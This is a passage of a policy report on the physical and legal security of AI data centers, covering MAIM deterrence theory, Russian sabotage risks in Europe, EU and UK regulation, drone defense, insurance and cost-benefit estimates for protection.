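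Supporters of MAIM therefore have a reason to keep data centers somewhat easy to sabotage. Delaney's list of policies for them includes not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American think tank IAPS, gives the opposite advice, because AI data centers are likely to tempt China and Russia to steal from them or sabotage them. IAPS's advice is better for any individual owner, because a weakness left open for one government's carefully limited sabotage is also open to thieves, extremists and every other government.

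The law does not support MAIM either. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. The UN Charter lets a state use force in self-defense if an armed attack occurs, and many governments would include an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is neither. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp what is at stake. Until norms change, a state that bombed a data center to stop a bid for dominance would probably be the aggressor.

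RAND researchers have proposed ways to reduce the danger without such threats. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, to watch each other's progress closely and to avoid falling far behind. He also wants the United States to disperse and protect its AI infrastructure, so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor resilience and the ability to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. These ideas suit the slow, uneven progress that Mazarr describes. They would be much less reassuring if one country made a sudden leap, because a promise not to attack would then be hardest to keep.

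### The Gladstone report

MAIM requires AI data centers to be vulnerable, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that American ones are. The brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris wrote it for Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They say relatively cheap attacks could disable today's top AI data centers for months, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. They also warn that spies could steal AI models and that components from China could contain hidden means of surveillance or sabotage. Sites still under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, probably have the same weaknesses. Edouard Harris said dozens of sites could end up as "stranded assets" because nobody can make them secure enough after they are built.

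The authors spent a year on the research, visiting a data center and interviewing security officials and operators. They say they heard of an attempted attack on an American AI data center that would have disabled it for months if it had succeeded.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the published version is redacted and doesn't name the companies involved. Keeping technical weaknesses secret is sensible, but readers then have to trust the authors, whose firm sells advice on the problem they describe. The claim about months of disruption is plausible for any attack that destroys equipment with a long delivery time. It is less convincing for AI data centers in general, since sites differ widely in their spare equipment and backup power. The possibility of cheap sabotage also doesn't show that an attacker could disable enough sites at once to stop a country's AI program, as MAIM would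 require.

### Has any government adopted the idea?

No government has publicly adopted MAIM. The United States tries to slow China's AI with export controls on chips, which deny China equipment without damaging anything. Military and intelligence services may have secret plans for sabotage, since preparing attacks on a rival's technology is part of their job, as Hendrycks and Khoja note. But those plans cannot deter a rival who doesn't know about them.

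The closest parallel to MAIM in the American policy debate is *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by CNAS, a Washington think tank. The report, by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, considers what the United States could do if China were about to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. The passages that TechRadar quotes are more cautious than its headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. In them, Stokes says that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and describes missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option. His plan is meant to keep China from developing AGI first, whereas MAIM is supposed to restrain both countries.

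*Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reacted angrily, calling such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warning that American officials might later adopt the idea. The commentary does not represent China's military planners, who may privately be considering similar options. But it suggests that many in China would see an American threat of this kind as aggression rather than an offer of mutual restraint.

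Delaney estimates how likely the prediction is to come true in the case of China trying to stop the United States. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose its place as a great power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The same figures imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States carries on, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. These are one researcher's guesses, but Delaney is fairly sympathetic to the theory and still expects a substantial risk that deterrence will fail after the sabotage has begun.

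### Europe as a host

American companies look abroad for data center sites partly because the largest AI training clusters need so much electricity, a constraint considered in Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. A European country that hosts such a cluster could become a target, and suffer any resulting fire or explosion, because of a project it does not control. The developer would decide what to train, and the developer's home government would negotiate with its rivals.

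A rival might even prefer to attack the European site, because the United States could seem less likely to retaliate for damage to an American company's building abroad than for damage to one at home. But most possible hosts belong to NATO, and a missile strike could start a war with the whole alliance, so the rival would be more likely to choose covert sabotage.

Russia may have a stronger motive than China to sabotage AI projects. Delaney notes that it cannot otherwise compete in AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country in this position might choose war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Russia already has people in Europe who can recruit arsonists. There is no public evidence that it has used them to slow anyone's AI development, and the war in Ukraine explains its suspected targets so far much better.

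A host government could lower the risk by finding out what the developer is doing and allowing inspections. It could then credibly tell a worried rival that no dangerous project was under way. It would need the right to demand this information from the developer, ideally before approving the site. A promise that the data center only answers users' questions would not be enough. An intelligence recursion would need a great many chips to run the AI systems doing the research, and an operator could switch chips to that work without any change visible to satellites.

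## How exposed Europe's AI facilities are and what protects them

Companies and governments are still planning many of Europe's biggest AI facilities, so they can decide how to protect them before the chips arrive. In peacetime the main dangers are arsonists, hackers and covert drones. A war with Russia would add missiles, but Recorded Future considers a Russian military operation against NATO territory improbable over the next three to five years (*Preparing for Russia's New Generation Warfare in Europe*, 2026).

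### Where Europe's computing is

Most of Europe's commercial data centers are around Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. Operators settled there because customers were close and large internet exchange points made it easy to reach other networks. Data centers used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's statistics office. New grid connections have become hard to get in several of these cities.

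Training an AI model takes a lot of cheap power but doesn't have to happen near users, which is one reason developers are considering sites in northern Europe. Finland has about 35 data centers of more than one megawatt and over 100 new projects, according to *Finnish intelligence agency warns of security risks tied to foreign-owned data centers* (Gençtürk, 2026). *芬蘭資料中心管理鬆散*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, counts over 120 data centers but only 28 projects, with €12 billion of confirmed investment. The first count leaves out small sites, and its list of projects probably includes early proposals that developers may drop. In 2025, companies announced a site near Narvik, in northern Norway, that was to have 230 megawatts of power and 100,000 Nvidia chips.

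Europe also has public supercomputers, which researchers and startups use to train AI models and for other work. The most powerful, JUPITER in Jülich, western Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Others are in Finland, Italy and Spain.

The EU now wants to help pay for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, roughly four times as many as JUPITER. Each would cost an estimated three to five billion euros. In 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest, proposing 60 sites in 16 countries. Large sites make training easier, but if the EU builds all five, losing one would remove a fifth of the program's chips.

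### What would make a site attractive to Russia

Judging by its targets so far, Russia would most want to attack data centers that hold copies of Ukrainian state records or work for Ukraine's army. Those working for the army are probably the more attractive targets, because destroying one copy of a record achieves little if Ukraine has others.

AI facilities may also be targets for their symbolic value. According to UA.News, IISS found that Russia mainly attacks what Ukraine's war effort depends on, but also attacks civilian infrastructure and high-profile targets to undermine public confidence. A gigafactory that European leaders had publicly opened would be a high-profile target even if it did no military work. A fire at the edge of the site might be enough to undermine confidence, since pictures of smoke would spread whether or not the chips survived.

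Being close to Russia matters less for sabotage than for war, because recruits can travel. In a war, Finland and the Baltic states would be within range of far more Russian weapons than western Europe. Stray or deliberate drone flights are also more likely near the border. NATO fighters shot down a Russian drone that had entered Lithuania from Belarus, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 24 Канал.

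Russia may also have reason to leave some data centers alone, because it can use them. Veli-Pekka Kivimäki, an analyst at Supo, Finland's security and intelligence service, says authoritarian states could get around export controls by investing in computing power in a country like Finland and using it there, according to ERR's *Soome kaitsepolitsei hoiatab andmekeskustega seotud julgeolekuohtude eest*. Media Land, a Russian cybercrime group under EU sanctions, used network equipment in Finland, United Daily News reports. An intelligence service that rents European servers through a front company would not want to destroy them. But this protects only the sites it uses, and one Russian service may not know what another is renting.

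### What the security services warn about

German security authorities believe data centers and AI infrastructure are increasingly targets for left-wing extremists and foreign actors, the newspaper Welt am Sonntag reported in June 2026. Their assessment is one of the few official warnings in Europe to mention AI facilities so directly. *Bericht: Verfassungsschutz fürchtet Angriffe auf Rechenzentren* (2026), on the news site FinanzNachrichten.de, summarizes the newspaper's report.

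*Data Centre Security*, guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), treats a destructive attack on a data center as less likely than an attempt to steal or corrupt its data. It adds that the loss of service could have huge cascading effects.

Pool Re is a government-backed British company that insures insurers against terrorism. Its report *Terrorism Threat to Data Centres* (2026) finds a "realistic possibility", which it defines as 40% to 54%, that terrorists could have the intent to attack data centers in Britain. The chance of an attack is lower, because most people with such an intent never act on it. Pool Re thinks any attack would most probably come from one person or a small group using simple means, who would almost certainly target equipment rather than people.

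The only British case on Pool Re's list is from 2007, when newspapers reported that a cell linked to al-Qaeda had planned to attack a London internet hub. The details of the plan remain unclear. Pool Re finished collecting intelligence on 26 January 2026, five weeks before the first strikes on Amazon, so its assessment doesn't cover any of that year's attacks on data centers.

Supo has also warned about data centers, but its concern is who owns and uses them. Kivimäki says a foreign company that rents land in Finland and builds a data center on it can escape the security authorities' attention entirely. Some operators do not want to know who their customers are.

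When the same services discuss Russian sabotage, they mostly name targets other than data centers. Supo's Lotta Hakala said in September that Russia was mainly targeting military support for Ukraine and that Finland was not immune (Simojoki 2026, *Venäjä on lisännyt sabotaasejaan Euroopassa*). The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Assessment of the hybrid threat to Denmark* rates the threat of sabotage against the armed forces as high and the threat of destructive cyberattacks on the country as medium. In July German domestic intelligence told arms makers that their employees could become targets of attacks (ntv 2026, *Verfassungsschutz ruft Rüstungsbranche zur Wachsamkeit auf*).

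Norway's security service, PST, said on 12 November that it expected Russian sabotage in the country within a year and that people could die. It named defense plants, companies that work with the military, logistics firms and energy infrastructure as the most vulnerable, according to Defence24's *Norway warns of Russian sabotage as threat to critical infrastructure grows* (2026). PST had found no physical sabotage in Norway, but knew that people linked to Russian intelligence had scouted possible targets.

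These priorities match what saboteurs have done. UNN's *Russian sabotage incidents in Europe increased by 16% over the year* (2026) reports that transport and industry were the most frequent targets in the year to September 2026. They are also better targets than data centers for a state that wants to delay supplies to Ukraine. An explosion that closes a railway delays the shells on the train. A destroyed machine for making drone parts may take months to replace, whereas a well-run data center can often switch to a copy of its software in another country.

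The distinction is less clear for companies that do computing for the arms industry. UNN's *Norway reports an increased threat of Russian sabotage* (2026) says PST's list includes firms that provide services to defense companies. In Britain, ministers privately briefed the heads of critical infrastructure and defense companies in November, according to Associated Press' *British officials warn UK firms aiding Ukraine to brace for Russian sabotage* (2026). Data centers have counted as critical infrastructure there since 2024. So a data center may be on these lists because of a customer, even though the lists don't include data centers as a category.

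### What the law requires

Two EU directives from 2022 aim to protect important services. NIS2 mainly covers cybersecurity, and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) mainly covers physical threats such as floods, accidents, terrorism and sabotage. National governments must write the rules of both directives into their own law.

NIS2 covers cloud providers and companies that offer data center services, generally if they have at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in annual turnover. They must assess their risks, control access, keep backups and plan how to continue after a disaster. They must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Fines for the most important companies can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NIS2 is a cybersecurity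 law, but it also requires companies to protect the physical environment of their computers, so an operator that ignored the risk of arson could be in breach.

CER covers physical protection in much more detail. Each government had until 17 July 2026 to identify the companies its society cannot do without. These critical entities must assess every relevant risk and take measures such as fences, detection equipment, access control and plans for alternative supplies. They can also ask for background checks on people in sensitive jobs.

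However, Article 8 of CER exempts digital infrastructure from these duties, along with banks and financial markets. Governments still have to identify critical data centers and include them in national risk assessments, and may offer them help. Lawmakers reasoned that NIS2 already covers all hazards and that companies should not have to satisfy two sets of rules. The exemption does reduce paperwork, but it means that a power company has a detailed legal duty to plan against sabotage while a data center has a general one, often supervised by an agency whose expertise is in software. Member states may set stricter rules.

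The introduction to NIS2 says that data center services exclude data centers that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. A company that rents out AI chips is covered as a cloud provider, but a developer that trains models only for itself, in its own building, might not be. If that developer falls under NIS2 because of another service, its data center may still be covered indirectly.

Germany's lower house of parliament passed the KRITIS-Dachgesetz, a law to implement CER, on 29 January 2026, less than four weeks after the big Berlin blackout began. As a rule, the law treats a facility as critical if it supplies at least 500,000 people. The facility's operator has to register, assess risks, write a resilience plan and report serious disruptions. The law largely keeps the exemption for information technology and telecoms. The threshold also suits a waterworks better than an AI training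 cluster, because a cluster supplies nobody until the model is finished, no matter how much its loss would cost.

Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gives operators closer contact with the government and priority help in an emergency, but it does not by itself impose any duties. In *Designating UK data centres as critical national infrastructure*, the law firm Slaughter and May expects the designation to make investors see less risk in data centers and regulators look at them more closely. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose binding duties. As introduced in November 2025, it covers data centers of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for itself. It would therefore cover a large private training cluster, which is an improvement on NIS2.

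The Nordic countries have started with a more basic step, finding out which data centers exist. *Datasentre blir sikkerhetspolitikk*, an opinion piece in Digi.no, reports that Norway makes operators register, and also calls for more geographic spread. A Finnish bill on foreign investment would require advance permits for data centers above 100 megawatts and for smaller ones that provide vital services or work on AI or quantum technology, according to ERR. The law is expected to take effect in 2027. A permit system lets the state ask about fences, backups and military customers before construction, when changes are cheapest.

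### Who may act against a drone

Data center owners are usually not allowed to bring down a drone. In June 2026, German domestic intelligence warned companies that drones were becoming a tool for targeted spying and sabotage. It advised them to film and report drones but not shoot at them, to switch off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth during a sighting, and to keep offices out of view (Rinke, 2026, *Verfassungsschutz warnt Firmen vor Gefahren durch Drohnen*). These precautions make spying harder but do not protect against drones carrying explosives.

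Stopping the drone is a job for the police and, if they ask for help, the armed forces. British companies are in a similar position, since the law restricts radio jamming and makes it a crime to damage a drone, which it treats as an aircraft. This caution makes sense because a jammer can disrupt other people's communications, a drone that crashes can hurt someone, and many suspicious drones turn out to be harmless.

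A drone flying at 72 kilometers an hour covers two kilometers in 100 seconds, so police could stop it only if they were already at the site. The German radar maker Hensoldt has asked for permission to shoot down drones over its own plants, according to 24 Канал. Giving that permission to a few trained teams at exceptional sites could be sensible, but if every data center had it, the accidents would probably outnumber the attacks prevented, since nobody is known to have flown an armed drone at a data center in an EU or NATO country.

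### Which defense deals with which failure

| Defense | The failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Distant copies | Data is lost for good | The service stays down without machines to run it |
| Dispersal | One attack stops everything | Training needs fast links, and there are more sites to guard |
| Guarding | An intruder reaches the equipment | Drones, hackers and power lines outside the fence |
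| Hardening | Fire or fragments destroy the chips | Power and cooling that come from outside |
| Spare equipment | Repairs take many months | Destroyed buildings, and chips if there are no spares |
| Drone defense | A drone reaches the building | Missiles, arson and legal limits on its use |

Keeping a copy of a model at a distant site is the best-value protection, because storing a few terabytes costs almost nothing compared with training the model again. The customers who suffered losses in the Gulf and at Yandex had no usable copy elsewhere. Copies preserve an AI developer's existing work, but the developer also needs spare chips to continue working, just as Datagroup in Kyiv needed spare machines to keep its services running.

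President Putin has told private data centers in Russia to keep 10% of their capacity available for state systems and hand it over within 24 hours if a new government commission demands it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Putin demands Russian data centers supply capacity to the state*. Ten private data centers could then replace one state data center of the same size. European governments could pay for a similar arrangement by contract, without waiting for a war. It would suit tax records and hospital systems, which run on ordinary servers, but would do little for a large training run, because a tenth of the capacity at each of ten separate clusters can't match a single fast machine.

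Guarding works well against the amateurs Russia mostly hires, as it did in Vilnius. Protection starts before anyone reaches the fence, since attackers usually study a site first. NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks* advises owners to keep sensitive design details out of public planning files, and the British alert in November told companies to identify places from which someone could watch them. Planning files also show residents how much water and power a data center will use, though. Owners can justify withholding room layouts for security, but withholding those figures would hide them from the people entitled to object.

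Guards and other staff can also be a risk. Pool Re sees a realistic possibility that staff could let an attacker in, or use their access to a shared site to damage another company's data. Data Centre Review warns of attacks that combine computer intrusion with physical sabotage. If a hacker can unlock the doors or disable the cameras, the guards and the people who monitor the network need to talk to each other.

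Some former officials and industry insiders want data center security to be closer to that of nuclear plants, Bloomberg Government reports. That seems excessive for most data centers. Nuclear plants are heavily protected because an accident could endanger people far away, whereas the worst fire in a server hall mainly harms the people in the building and the owner's finances. Small companies can find even ordinary security hard to afford. Defense executives told the Financial Times that startups struggle with the cost, according to The Brussels Times' *European security agencies warned about Russian sabotage plans*. A small computing firm that works for a drone maker may therefore be among the likelier targets and among the least able to pay for guards.

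Russia has the most recent experience of protecting data centers from drones. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) reports that the country's digital ministry has approved recommendations that sort data centers into three classes. The top class contains sites whose damage would disrupt government work for at least an hour. The ministry recommends putting new top-class sites underground or in bunkers. It also recommends making existing data centers harder to see from the air and giving them several layers of defense. Operators have already started putting up netting. The Insider says the measures could raise providers' prices by up to 10%.

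European owners have less reason to copy the bunkers than the practice of sorting data centers by what their failure would interrupt. This is better than sorting them by size, because a small site that runs a country's emergency dispatch system may matter more to the public than an AI gigafactory. Walls between transformers and between data halls are useful in Europe too, because they also limit accidental fires like the one in Strasbourg.

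No owner can protect everything a data center needs. 24 Канал reports that Juha Räsänen, head of the Finnish energy company Savon Voima, says it is practically impossible to make power distribution networks fully secure and that people should learn to be patient about outages. An AI developer that chooses to do without backup power should therefore decide in advance whether the savings are worth a few days of lost training.

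### Insurance

Property insurance normally excludes war, because a war can damage so many buildings at once that no insurer could pay. The exclusion usually applies to invasion, acts of foreign enemies and hostilities, even without a declaration of war. A Russian missile strike on a European data center would clearly fall under it. Insurers often sell war or terrorism cover separately, at a price that depends on the risk. The cost of insuring data centers in the Gulf has risen, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

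Insurance coverage for sabotage by a hired arsonist is much less clear. If the police catch a man who acted for money, the fire looks like a crime, which an ordinary policy usually covers. If investigators then connect him to the GRU, the insurer may argue that the fire was a hostile act by a foreign state. Courts generally expect an insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so weak evidence of state involvement helps the owner. A government that publicly blames Russia may gain diplomatic support but make it harder for the owner to collect on the policy.

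Insurers have cited war exclusions to refuse large claims in at least two disputes. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which Western governments blamed on the GRU, and its insurers refused to pay. An American appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023 because the exclusion's wording was about military action, and the parties later settled. In 2024 the company that owns the Nord Stream pipelines sued its insurers in London for over €400 million after they also cited a war exclusion.

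Merck's victory may not help future victims of cyberattacks, because insurers have changed their contracts. Since 2023 the Lloyd's market in London has required cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Terrorism insurance might not cover such attacks either. In Britain the Treasury decides whether an event counts as terrorism for Pool Re's purposes, and Pool Re thinks it highly unlikely that a state's cyberattack on a data center would qualify. Before signing, owners should therefore ask which of their policies would cover arson ordered by a foreign intelligence service.

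Insurers could also face large losses. Suspected Russian sabotage caused hundreds of millions of euros in physical damage across Europe from 2022 to 2025, and indirect losses were probably several times higher, according to S&P Global's *Russia-Directed Sabotage in Europe* (2025). A fire that destroyed 40% of a €4 billion gigafactory would cause a loss of €1.6 billion, more than all the physical damage from suspected Russian sabotage in those four years.

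### When protection pays

Suppose protecting a €4 billion gigafactory costs €80 million, or 2% of its value, and reduces the damage from a successful attack from 40% of the site's value to 20%. The protection then saves €800 million per attack. Over ten years, it is worth the cost if the chance of such an attack is higher than 1% a year, because at 1% the expected saving is 10 × 1% × €800 million, or €80 million.

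The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Cost of protection | Loss without it | Loss with it | Yearly chance at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 20% | 1% |
| 2% | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.2% | 40% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 87% | 43.5% | 2.3% |

The third row could describe cheap steps such as better locks, cameras and a well-placed wall. The last row uses figures from a Russian investor, Roman Khustuzyan, in TechRadar's *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar* (2026). He argues that extra costs of 5% to 10% are small compared with losing 87% of a data center's value and months of work. But the two figures shouldn't be compared directly, because the owner pays for protection whether or not an attack comes and suffers the loss only if one does. A large site probably faces a yearly risk above 2.3% in Russia, where TechRadar counts five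 data centers attacked in October alone, but almost certainly not in the EU.

IISS recorded about 90 incidents in Europe in the year to September 2026, and none is publicly known to have been an attack on a data center. Even if 3% of all such incidents targeted data centers, there would be a 6% chance of seeing none among 90 (0.97⁹⁰), so a rough upper estimate is three attacks a year. If Europe has 1,000 data centers of significant size, which is an assumption and probably a low one, each would face a yearly chance of attack of at most 0.3%. Most of these attacks would also do much less damage than 40%. For an average data center, the cheap measures are worth buying, but sabotage alone does not justify the 2% package.

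Averages are misleading, though, because Russia chooses its targets. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 data centers work for Ukraine's armed forces and attract two of the three attacks. Each of those 50 then has a 4% chance of being attacked in a year, well above the threshold, while each of the others has about a 0.1% chance. An owner can therefore judge its risk better from what it knows about its own customers than from any national threat level.

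War adds a risk that is even harder to estimate. If the chance of a war between Russia and NATO were 1% a year, and Russia hit one in five large data centers in such a war, each would face an additional 0.2% chance of being hit per year. But security measures designed to stop arsonists would not halve the damage from a missile.

The calculation also leaves out two effects on other people. Customers lose money when a data center stops, and the owner does not repay most of it. If their losses were as large as the owner's and protection halved them too, protection would be worthwhile for society at a yearly chance of 0.5%, but for the owner only at 1%. That is an argument for legal duties or subsidies. But a fence may only send a hired arsonist to another site, which would shift some of the losses to another owner instead of preventing them. Distant copies and spare capacity avoid this problem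 because they reduce the damage from an attack without making other sites more attractive targets.
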